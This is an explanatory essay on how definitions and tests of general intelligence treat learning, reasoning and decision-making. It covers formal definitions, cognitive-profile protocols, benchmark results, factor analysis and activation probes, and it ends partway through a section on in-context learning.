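# Learning, Reasoning and Decision-Making as Capacities That General Intelligence Requires

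## What learning, reasoning and decision-making mean, and why general intelligence is said to need them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could do about as wide a range of mental work as a person can. Researchers disagree over what such a machine would have to do, but most accounts include learning, reasoning and decision-making, a list that comes from the study of people. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) quotes a statement, signed by 52 experts, that intelligence includes the ability to reason, plan, solve problems and learn from experience.

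Legg and Hutter also give the basic argument for why a general system would need such capacities. They define an agent as any system that observes an environment, such as a game, a computer or a job, acts in it and receives the consequences. They argue that an agent without one of these capacities would cope with a narrower range of environments. An agent that cannot learn is limited to what its makers foresaw, and one that cannot reason can handle only cases it has already met. Even an agent that knows a great deal will fail if it chooses the wrong action.

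### A machine with two buttons

Learning, reasoning and decision-making are easiest to tell apart by their inputs and outputs. Learning turns experience into changed future behaviour, reasoning turns premises or evidence into conclusions, and decision-making turns beliefs and goals into an action. These definitions don't specify how a system works internally, and a single neural network may well use the same parts for all three.

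Take a machine with two buttons, left and right. Each press pays one coin or nothing, and the player knows no more than that. Suppose the first eight presses go like this:

| Press | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | right | left | left | right | right | left | left | right |
| Coins | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In the learning step, the player estimates how often each button pays by keeping a tally. Left paid twice in four presses, and so did right, so each button seems to pay about half the time. If each button had a fixed chance of paying, further presses would make these two estimates more precise, and there would be nothing else to learn.

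The reasoning step is to look for a rule that explains the results. Every coin came just after a change of button, and every repeat paid nothing, so perhaps a press pays only when it differs from the one before. The tally could never show this because it doesn't record the order of the presses. But the same eight results also fit the rule that every second press pays, whichever button it is, so the evidence so far can't distinguish between the two rules.

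The player must then decide whether to press left or right. The last press was right, so under the change rule left will now pay a coin and right will not. Under the rival rule, the ninth press pays nothing either way. A player who wants coins should therefore press left. That press also tests the two rules, since getting a coin would refute the rival rule and getting nothing would refute the change rule. Here the most profitable press is also the most informative, but often the two differ, and the player must give up a likely coin to learn something.

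The change rule is a simplified version of an environment that Legg and Hutter use to compare some very simple agents. One agent keeps a table of the average reward after each action, takes the best-looking action 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. It never discovers that it should alternate. A second agent, whose table also covers the previous action, does. It succeeds by keeping better records, without drawing an inference in any rich sense. So in the example above, we can't tell from the coins alone whether a player is reasoning or just keeping records.

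Decision-making can also fail on its own. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent stands at the bottom of a playground slide. Resting earns a small reward. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next turn earns sixteen times what resting on that turn would. An agent that maximises only its next reward stays at the bottom, even if it estimates every reward perfectly, because climbing is the better choice only when the rewards of both turns are added together.

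### How a language model is trained and used

Most of the current argument about general intelligence concerns language models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict text and usually train further to follow instructions and complete tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a neural network as passing information through layers of connected nodes, where each connection has a strength called a weight. When the network makes a mistake during training, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the network does better.

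Pre-training exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model in post-training. They may train it on more examples from one field, or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. For mathematics and computer code, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer.

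Developers now also train many models, called reasoning models, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference this makes with a riddle about something that is dark in the morning, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered directly gave "sugar cube". A reasoning model listed a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, compared each with the clues, and answered "coffee bean".

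Once the model goes into use, its weights normally stay fixed. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the standard cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Developers release updated versions, but a conversation with a user doesn't change the weights. One reason is that new training tends to overwrite what a network already knows, a problem that Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains is called catastrophic forgetting. Another is that if every piece of user feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist. Freezing also lets safety testers examine the same model that the public will get.

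Researchers are working on exceptions, such as the model in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan and colleagues, 2026), which edits its own weights. According to a commentary of the same title by Downes (2026), the researchers tested the model by giving it a broken version of itself to repair, so it had to work out which of 27 billion parameters to change.

A model with fixed weights can still respond to new information if that information is in its context, the text and other input available to it while it produces its next output. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last week, some software has looked the name up and put it in the context. Many researchers use the term "in-context learning" for a model's improvement at a task from examples or feedback in its context. Whether this counts as learning is disputed. Transformer's article reserves the word for changes to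 the weights. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) counts both in-context learning and changes to the weights, but adds that a robust system should also retain what it learns. By the input-and-output definition above, a model that presses differently after eight results has learned something, though it loses what it learned when the context is gone.

The software that fills the context is part of what people call the harness. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) explains that a language model on its own takes in text, puts out text and stops, with no memory between calls. The harness calls the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, feeds back the results and controls when the process stops. The model and harness together make an agent. "Scaffolding" is a near-synonym for "harness",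 though some developers use it only for the instructions and tool descriptions that the model works from.

At the two-button machine, the harness would write the record of presses into the context, the model would answer "left", and the harness would press the button, add the outcome to the record and call the model again. If the harness passed on only the running tally, no model could work out the change rule, however good its reasoning, because it would not see the order of the presses. So when an agent fails, the fault may lie outside the model. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from Anthropic, points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together. Burnell and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that a model's apparent intelligence then depends on its harness, much as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. They still recommend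 testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its inner workings and the parts may not be separable.

### Four definitions of general intelligence

Legg and Hutter name no capacities in their own definition. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turn that into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

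Here π is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action, given everything that has happened so far. μ is one environment, which likewise gives the probability of each next observation and reward. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. K(μ), the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 as much. Υ, the weighted total, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

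The weighting expresses Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Nearly everyone would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next. Legg and Hutter consider this preference for simplicity part of intelligence, so they weight simple environments heavily to ensure that agents who share it do well on average.

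The resulting ranking puts Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, below the crude table-keeping agent that cannot even learn to alternate. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing else, whereas the table-keeping agent picks up small regularities almost everywhere. This order seems right for a measure of generality, though it looks strange at first.

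Learning, reasoning and decision-making do not appear in the formula. Legg and Hutter regard intelligence as the effect of such capacities and say that other capacities, including some that humans lack, might produce the same effect. On this view the three are useful means, but it remains open whether they are strictly necessary. No program can compute K, so nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. The ranking of agents can also change with the programming language used to measure K. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) interprets the formula as a single-number measure of performance in decision-making and rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. This objection is serious because without the razor the weights have no obvious justification.

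In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) makes learning central by defining a system's intelligence as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". He judges that efficiency relative to the knowledge the system started with, the amount of experience it had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the test. Suppose two players know equally little about the button machine, and one finds the change rule after eight presses and the other after eight hundred. From then on both collect every coin, so their skill is equal, but by Chollet's definition the one who learned faster is more intelligent. A program with the rule built in would match their skill but show no intelligence by this definition, because its developer supplied the rule and the program did not have to learn it.

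Chollet separates the "intelligent system", which learns, from the "skill program" it produces, a frozen version of its ability at one task. His example of a skill program is a network that has finished training on a game. Decision-making belongs mostly to the skill program, which turns each situation into a response. A language model is hard to place in this scheme because its fixed weights resemble a skill program, but it does the job of an intelligent system when it works out a new rule from examples in its context. Chollet also rejects Legg and Hutter's ambition to put all possible agents on one absolute scale, arguing that human tasks are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully.

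Two more recent definitions start from human abilities and list them. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to at least match a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes its list from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists built up over a century from patterns in people's scores on many different tests. The list's ten components, weighted equally, are general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed.

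Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Legg, draw on psychology and neuroscience more broadly. Eight of their ten faculties are building blocks: perception, generation (producing outputs such as text or movements), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions (keeping behaviour directed at a goal). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

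Neither list has an entry called decision-making. Its parts are there, but under other headings:

| Capacity | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Long-term memory storage | Learning |
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning | Reasoning |
| Decision-making | Planning and adaptation, both within on-the-spot reasoning | Planning, inhibitory control and conflict resolution, within executive functions; reinforcement learning, within learning |

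In the DeepMind list, conflict resolution means choosing an appropriate action when information or goals contradict each other, which is close to the ordinary sense of decision-making. Reinforcement learning is learning from the rewards and punishments that actions bring. Judging how likely an action is to succeed falls under metacognition. The list omits a system's willingness to take risks because Burnell and colleagues class it as a propensity, something a system tends to do, and leave it for separate study.

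Hendrycks and colleagues give the capacity even less weight, with planning and adaptation worth one point each out of a hundred. In their adaptation task, the test-taker has to infer an unstated sorting rule from feedback. This resembles the button machine, but it mainly tests whether the test-taker finds the rule. Neither list clearly covers the choice at the ninth press, where the player weighs a likely coin against what the press would reveal, so a set of tests based on the individual headings could easily leave it out.

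### Whether there is one general intelligence at all

"There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," says Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She argues that different problems require different abilities, which can work against each other. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly, but their minds are changing so quickly that they are poor long-term planners. Gopnik expects similar limits in machines and calls AGI little more than "a very good marketing slogan".

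However, people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a common factor called g. Gary Lupyan, a cognitive neuroscientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, disputes this explanation in the same article, arguing that such tests measure what a culture currently values and teaches.

Definitions that list abilities mostly avoid this dispute, because a profile, meaning a separate score for each ability, does not assume that a single quantity underlies them all. A profile can even record the trade-off Gopnik describes, as a high score for learning beside a low one for planning. Her objection is stronger against a single total, such as Legg and Hutter's Υ or the overall AGI score that Hendrycks and colleagues also compute. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede this, noting that a system could score 90% overall with a zero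 for long-term memory storage and would then have a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the profile along with the total.

A profile of separate scores does not remove the trade-offs between capacities. Catastrophic forgetting is arguably one such trade-off, because a network that changes its weights quickly to learn something new may lose older knowledge. If such trade-offs are hard to avoid, a machine that is strong in every capacity will be harder to build than one would expect from the separate scores. Burnell and colleagues hypothesize that a general system needs every ability on the list, but the list does not prove this. They expect a system with a marked weakness in any one faculty to fail at some real tasks that most people can do, and they say researchers still have to show how each faculty relates to such tasks.

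## How tests measure the three capacities separately

Most tasks need learning, reasoning and decision-making together, so a test that measures only how often an agent succeeds can't show which of them failed. To separate the capacities, researchers can do part of the task for the agent and see what changes, or write tasks that depend mainly on one capacity. They can also look for patterns in the scores of many models, or for signs of separate capacities inside a network.

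### Locating the loss

In an invented example, an agent plays 100 episodes, each on a new two-button machine with its own hidden rule, and only the final press of each episode counts. Testers record whether the agent found the rule, whether it worked out from the rule which button would pay on that press, and whether it pressed that button.

| Step | Episodes that reached it | Episodes that passed it | Pass rate |
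|---|---|---|---|
| Learning: finding the rule | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| Reasoning: drawing the right consequence | 60 | 54 | 90% |
| Decision-making: acting on it | 54 | 36 | 67% |

The success rate is 36%. A second agent could find the rule in only 38 of 100 episodes, make a mistake in two of those and also score 36%. A third could work out the right button in 96 episodes but press it in only 36 of those. The success rate doesn't distinguish the second agent, which needs to learn better, from the third, which needs to act on its own conclusions more often.

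Even the full table is easy to misread. The first agent lost 18 of the 54 episodes that got as far as a decision, which is a third. Comparing only those 18 with the 40 episodes it lost to failures of learning understates its problem with decision-making.

Testers can check this by doing one of the steps for the agent. If they state the true rule at the start of every episode, and the later steps go as well as before, the agent should draw the right consequence in 90 episodes out of 100 and act on it in 60, which raises success from 36% to 60%. If they also tell the agent which button will give the reward, success should rise to about 67%. The remaining third of episodes must fail because the agent chooses badly or doesn't carry out its choice, since it has nothing left to learn or infer.

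The 60% forecast assumes that the steps don't affect one another. In practice, the agent probably found the rule in the easier episodes, and rules that are easy to find are also easier to apply. If it were given the hard rules too, it might succeed in only 50 episodes, and the shortfall would reveal weaknesses that didn't show up in the first run. An agent may also treat a rule it reads in its instructions differently from one it worked out itself.

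Luck also complicates the count. An agent that never found the rule and pressed at random would still get the coin half the time, so the 40 failures of learning would yield about 20 coins, and the agent would seem to succeed in 56 episodes. To find out whether it knew the rule, testers have to ask it, which may make it think harder than it otherwise would, or infer the answer from its other presses. The figures from 100 episodes are also rough. The 60% for learning could easily be ten points too high or too low, and the 67% for decision-making could be off by thirteen, so the testers couldn't tell which of the two was weaker.

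Tests of repeated choice divide the failures differently, into exploration loss, where the agent never gathered the evidence, and selection loss, where it had the evidence but chose badly.

### DeepMind's protocol

Doing a step for the agent works well when the task's steps are known. For general intelligence, Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose the broader approach of testing each of the ten faculties in their framework with its own tasks and comparing the results with people's.

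In the first of three stages, testers run the system on a wide range of tasks, each aimed at one ability so that a low score has one likely cause. The tasks should be held out, or kept private, because a system that saw the answers in training would show only recall. An independent third party should audit the tasks and the results. The tasks should range from easy to hard for people and vary in format, since the quirks of one format can raise or lower a score regardless of ability.

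In the second stage, people do the same tasks with the same instructions, response format and tools. Burnell and colleagues want a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They chose this group to cover the full range of human ability but still predict performance in situations that call for adult knowledge and some schooling.

In the third stage, the testers calculate the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system that beats 730 people out of 1,000 on the learning tasks is at about the 73rd percentile for learning. The ten percentiles make up its cognitive profile. Burnell and colleagues count a score below the human median on any faculty as a significant weakness. A system above the median on all ten would probably do well in many real situations, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten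 could match almost anyone in the sample. Burnell and colleagues prefer the 99th percentile to the top human score because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share is larger, but it must still be under half. A percentile is only a rank, so two systems that both beat everyone in the sample get the same score, even if one performs much better than the other.

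Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in such scores. Two of them are the quality of the tasks, including the wording of the prompts, and construct validity, which is whether a test measures the faculty it is meant to. For example, a reasoning test that depends on obscure facts partly measures knowledge. Learning and memory are especially hard to separate, though some failures clearly belong to one or the other. A system has failed to learn if it recalls its old knowledge but can't update it, and has failed to remember if it learns a fact and later loses it.

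The third source is randomness, because the same system can give very different results when it repeats the same task. Google DeepMind released a test of this, Humanity's First Exam, in November 2026. It has 544 prompts (Kelly, 2026, *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*) and checks whether models answer simple everyday questions correctly every time (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). If its errors are independent, a model that answers a question correctly 95% of the time has only a 60% chance of answering it correctly ten times in a row.

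The protocol applies to whole systems, including any built-in tools. Burnell and colleagues argue that a model is hard to separate from its harness, and that scores for a bare model would not represent how the system performs in use. They add that the human brain also consists of connected modules, yet we judge a person's intelligence without testing each module separately. However, tools can change what a test measures. If a system may search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the score reflects its searching. At a minimum, they propose giving the human participants the same tools.

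That remedy makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't restore the test of memory or settle which harness to use. The choice of harness can change the score a lot. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for the same OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, on the same set of games with two different harnesses. The whole-system score is the useful one for deciding whether to deploy a system. To find out which capacity is missing, testers also need runs in which only one part changes, as in the button example.

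### What the Kaggle competition produced

Good tests for such a protocol are scarce. Burnell and colleagues see large gaps for learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition, and many of the better existing tests are public, so models may have trained on them. In March 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle, a platform for data-science contests, therefore launched a competition for new tests. Burnell and colleagues announced $200,000 in prizes and five tracks, one for each of those four abilities and one for executive functions. Reasoning had no track because the organisers chose the abilities with the largest gaps in testing. The competition covered decision-making mainly through the executive functions track, which was for planning and self-control.

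One winner in that track was Turn Bench, a set of short games described in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. The designer wanted games with simple rules and one clear winning strategy, so that a bad move would point to a particular weakness. In the farm games, a player either gathers resources each turn or spends several turns building a farm that produces them automatically. Partway through, the target changes, and the player may have to change plans.

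Some models reasoned badly from the start. Others noticed the change and still didn't adapt. In one game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku had spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a critical mistake, added "I must finish what I started", and kept building. This seems to be a failure at the third step of the invented example, where the agent reaches the right conclusion but doesn't act on it.

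The battle games are harder to interpret. Players have to discover which creatures beat which, and the match-ups may change during play. The model Qwen3-30B found an ideal match on its third turn, but then spent turns re-testing worse ones. It committed to the ideal match around turn 13, just as the game reversed the match-ups, and it didn't explore again. The designer attributes this to a mixture of poor working memory and inflexibility. It could equally be poor judgement about when more information is worth a turn, and the record of moves isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

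All five of the designer's human testers found the games trivial, but five people are far from the representative sample that the protocol requires. The designer also concedes that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and has not been shown to give stable results when the prompt changes. A score therefore depends on both the model's ability and how well the prompt elicits it.

Measuring one capacity through another is hard, as an idea the designer considered for the metacognition track shows. A model's stated confidence may have no bearing on what it does, so the idea was to infer its confidence from bets instead. If a right answer wins one coin and a wrong one loses four, a player who wants coins should answer only when at least 80% sure, so each decision indicates something about the player's confidence. But the inference works only if the player is rational and indifferent to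 risk. A model that judges its chances well but bets badly would appear to have misjudged them.

*Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes another entry to the executive-functions track, its author's own, which asked models to draw up staff rotas. Conventional software can compute the best possible rota, so a model's answer gets a score from 0 to 100 instead of a pass or fail. The problems range from 105 shifts to 3,360, and the average score across models fell from 81.5 on small problems to 58.3 on medium ones and 28.6 on large ones. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100 to 53.8. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on small problems, by 97.7 to 88.1, but lost to it on large ones, by 31.2 to 47.6.

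The creator says the test isolates planning from general reasoning. This is doubtful for the large problems, where a model must also track thousands of assignments without error, so the decline could come from memory or bookkeeping as much as from planning. The models rank differently at different problem sizes, so a planning score means little unless the problem size is reported with it.

The judges announced the results on 1 June. An opinion piece, nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, reports that one of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty. It also reports complaints on the forum Hacker News that an AI had plainly written another winning entry. Even if the complaints are right, that entry could still contain a sound test. Despite the prize, showing that it does would still take the independent checking and human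 comparison that the protocol calls for.

### Scores on a human-style battery

Hendrycks and colleagues took a more direct route and adapted the tests that psychologists use on people. They argue that a general task may let a system compensate for a missing ability with some other strategy, whereas psychologists have spent decades developing tests that isolate abilities. Each of their ten components contributes up to ten points to a total of 100. They published scores for two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

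| Component | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The component nearest to reasoning gained the most, from 0 to 7, while the one nearest to learning stayed at 0. The storage tasks behind that score test only whether a system keeps new information from recent experience, such as a story or a user's preferences, and can use it later. GPT-5 could still pick up a rule from examples in its context, which this battery counts partly under reasoning. Its learning score would be above 0 if the definition of learning included in-context learning.

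The scores are also old. Hendrycks and colleagues list no model later than GPT-5 on the project's website. Updating the scores would take some work, because the battery is a collection of task descriptions that people apply by hand, using the best tests available at the time. This approach keeps the battery from going out of date, but also means two assessors could reach different totals for the same model.

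Hendrycks and colleagues weight the components equally to give priority to breadth. Seeing and hearing account for 10 of the 30 points that separate the two models. A system that learned, reasoned and chose perfectly but worked only with text would lose at least 20 points, while one that could see and hear but retained nothing new would lose 10. There is no obvious reason why hearing should count as much as the ability to retain what one learns. Adding the scores also lets a high score on one component offset a low score on another. With a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores, GPT-5's total would be zero because one of its component scores is zero. That is too harsh for most purposes, but it shows how much the 57% depends on the choice of formula.

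Tests designed for people may measure something different in a machine. When a psychologist reads out a list of digits and asks a person to repeat it, the score reflects the limits of that person's short-term memory. A language model that has the list in its context can look at it again, so a perfect score is little evidence of how much information it can keep track of while solving a problem. The same score also may not predict the same behaviour elsewhere in a machine as it does in a person. These tests are useful for people because decades of research have established what their scores predict.

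Burnell and colleagues criticise earlier efforts, including this one, for covering too little of human cognition and lacking robust comparisons with human performance. Part of the deeper objection also applies to their own list, because it too comes from research on people. They accept that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines and that machines may have some that people lack. Turn Bench's designer goes further and doubts that terms for human mental abilities fit language models at all. A test can still be useful if it predicts what a system will do, whatever the ability is called.

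### What the scores of many models have in common

The approaches so far decide in advance which abilities exist. Factor analysis works in the other direction, from scores to abilities. The analyst starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each test, and calculates how strongly each pair of tests correlates. The next step is to look for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that would produce those correlations. With one factor the equation is:

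x_ij = λ_j g_i + e_ij

Here x_ij is model i's score on test j, on a scale where the average model scores 0 and the standard deviation is 1. The model's level on the common factor is g_i, and the test's loading, λ_j, measures how closely scores on the test follow that factor. The last term, e_ij, is the effect of everything else on the score. Two tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should correlate at 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the reasoning tests correlate with one another more than their loadings predict, the analyst adds a second factor for reasoning.

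Item-response models apply a similar idea to single questions. In a common version, the chance that model i answers question j correctly is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(θ_i − b_j)))

θ_i is the model's ability, b_j is the question's difficulty, and a_j says how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% for a question with a_j = 1 and 88% for one with a_j = 2. Unlike a plain average, this gives more weight to questions that separate models sharply, and it allows comparisons between models that answered different questions. Burnell and colleagues suggest it as a possible way to combine the tasks within a faculty. The basic version assumes a single ability, but analysts can give each model several.

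Studies of language models have found both a general factor and narrower ones. *Revealing the Structure of Language Model Capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which it labelled reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) analysed 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, along with a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing.

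These results conflict less than they seem to. Narrow factors can correlate with one another, and an analyst can describe that correlation as a general factor above them. The number of factors also depends on which tests the analysis includes. Both studies relied on benchmarks made up largely of fixed questions, so neither could have found a separate factor for exploring an environment or for retaining what a model learned a week earlier. The earlier study's results are also less stable because it covered only 29 models.

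The research group Epoch AI fits a curve like the one above to whole benchmarks, and its Capabilities Index gives each model a single number. In Epoch's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Burnham (2025) used principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis, to examine what such a number leaves out. He found one dominant dimension of general capability and a second that separated out models that were good at working as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern typical of Anthropic's Claude models at the time.

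*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) rates each question on 18 scales for how much it demands of, say, logical reasoning or knowledge of a field, instead of extracting abilities from correlations. It then measures a model's ability on each scale by how the model's success falls as the demand rises. The paper profiles 15 models this way and finds that many benchmarks also demand abilities other than the ones they are meant to measure. This method is better suited than a general factor to measuring capacities separately, because it can describe a weakness that all models share. However, its results depend on ratings that a language model supplied.

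A single model can have large gaps between its abilities even when there is a strong common factor, because the factor describes how models differ from one another. Suppose ten abilities each have a loading of 0.9 on the factor, which would be very high. The factor would then explain 81% of the variation in each ability, but the remaining 19% is enough to put a typical model's best and worst abilities about 1.3 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance from the 25th percentile of models to the 75th.

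Weaknesses common to all models don't show up in the analysis. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for long-term memory storage, and a test on which every model scores zero can't correlate with anything because its scores don't vary. An analyst would have to drop it, and the remaining tests might then produce a strong general factor even though every model had the same memory deficit. The cause of a general factor is also uncertain. Newer and larger models tend to have more training of every kind, which would raise all their scores together even if the underlying abilities were quite separate. Ilić and Gignac did find that models with more parameters tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns.

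One way to check whether a few numbers describe a model well is to use them to predict its answers. In Stanford AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition*, which ran from September to November 2026, entrants submitted programs that predict whether a given AI system answered a given question correctly. Predictions were graded by Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A prediction of 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong. The organisers scored each system separately, so that good predictions for most systems would not mask poor ones for an unusual system.

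### Looking inside the model

All these methods infer capacities from behaviour. Two studies from 2026 looked for separate capacities in language models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Both concern reasoning, and neither tested learning from feedback or choosing between actions.

Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026), in *Logical subspace in LLMs*, examined two fairly small models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma 4 12B. At each layer, Qwen represents each piece of text as a list of 4,096 numbers, or a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A subspace is a smaller set of directions within that space, like a line in a room. Kean and Boix-Adsera wanted to know how few directions a model needs to judge whether an argument is valid.

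They used more than 10,000 short arguments. In one, a desk that is cool must be pink, the desk is pink, and therefore it is cool, which doesn't follow. At a chosen layer they replaced the activations h with

μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the average activation on neutral text and the columns of U are the directions to keep. This erases all variation in the other directions, and the remaining layers then run as usual. A training procedure adjusted U until the model's answers came as close as possible to the original ones. In the reverse test, they erased only the chosen directions and kept everything else.

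Two directions in a middle layer of Qwen, and one in Gemma, were enough for judging arguments. With only those directions left, the models still judged 96% to 99% of arguments correctly on average, including arguments made of nonsense words, but their accuracy on factual questions, word recall, cognitive control and multiplication fell to chance or below. Erasing only those directions reduced accuracy on the arguments to about 50%, which is chance, and hardly changed the other abilities.

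This is good evidence that something specific to logic occupies its own small part of the activations, but it is less clear whether that something is the reasoning itself. The directions come from about the layer where a simple classifier can first detect whether the argument is valid, and all the earlier layers ran undisturbed. The model may already have drawn the inference by then, and the one or two directions may only represent the resulting yes-or-no answer, which would fit easily in one direction.

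Kean and Boix-Adsera also checked whether a subspace might simply control the choice between two labels, since the models answered "1" for valid and "2" for invalid. They found this problem in the last layer they examined in Qwen, where erasing the subspace ruined performance on factual questions with answers labelled 1 and 2 but didn't affect the same questions when the labels were A and B. The middle-layer results don't have this flaw, but they apply only to single-step inferences in models that answered without writing out their reasoning. Both interventions reduced performance on a task with several steps of deduction, so longer reasoning may need more of the network.

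Kean and Boix-Adsera also summarise evidence for both specialised and shared mechanisms. Han and colleagues (2026) found partly separate groups of neurons for language and for executive, physical and social reasoning, and disabling one group mainly impaired performance on its own kind of task. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) found a shared workspace that supports flexible inference, though routine inference can happen without it. A model could well have both, with specialised parts feeding into a shared one.

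Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, studied models that write out their reasoning. They divided solutions to mathematical problems into passages and had GPT-5 label each as one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, breaking a problem into parts, deducing or doing arithmetic. They then trained a simple classifier to recognise the operation from the models' activations and tested it on passages it hadn't trained on.

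Their measure, AUROC, is the chance that the classifier ranks a random passage of the right type above a random passage of another type, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For Qwen3-8B, a classifier using the activations scored 0.937, one using only the words scored 0.849, and one using only the passage's position in the solution scored 0.718. Much of the signal is therefore in the wording, but the activations contain more. The signal at the start of a passage also weakened when the researchers stopped the model from attending to the 30 pieces of text just before the passage, so the signal depends partly on the reasoning so far.

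In solutions with wrong final answers, Jeong and colleagues could identify which operation a model was performing almost as well in passages with errors (0.955) as in passages without them (0.971). The drop was clearest for deduction and arithmetic, and recall showed little difference. Such signals are therefore of limited use to testers, because identifying an operation doesn't show whether the model performs it well.

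The labels are a weak point, since GPT-5 agreed with the majority of human labellers on 64 of 84 sampled passages. The categories also describe only what the text appears to be doing. The study covered only mathematics and problems that require applying theorems. Recognising an operation in the activations is weaker evidence than erasing it and finding that one ability fails, because a network can contain information that it never uses.

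## Learning from examples and feedback within one session

A language model's weights stay fixed while people use it, but its answers can improve within a session as it draws on material in its context, such as a few worked examples, a manual, or a record of actions and their results. This is called "in-context learning", a term that *Nested Learning* (2025) traces to Brown and colleagues, whose 2020 definition included the use of knowledge from pre-training.

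### How fixed weights produce a changed answer

Suppose a user types "4 → 9, 7 → 15, 10 → 21, 6 →". The model splits the text into short pieces and turns each piece into a list of numbers. In every layer, an operation called attention updates the numbers at each position using those at earlier positions, so the numbers at the final arrow come to depend on the three completed pairs. The last layer converts those numbers into a probability for each possible next piece of text. The three pairs should make "13" much more likely than it would be without them, because doubling and adding one fits all three.

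The weights, which control how much each position draws on the others, are the same either way, and only the activations differ.

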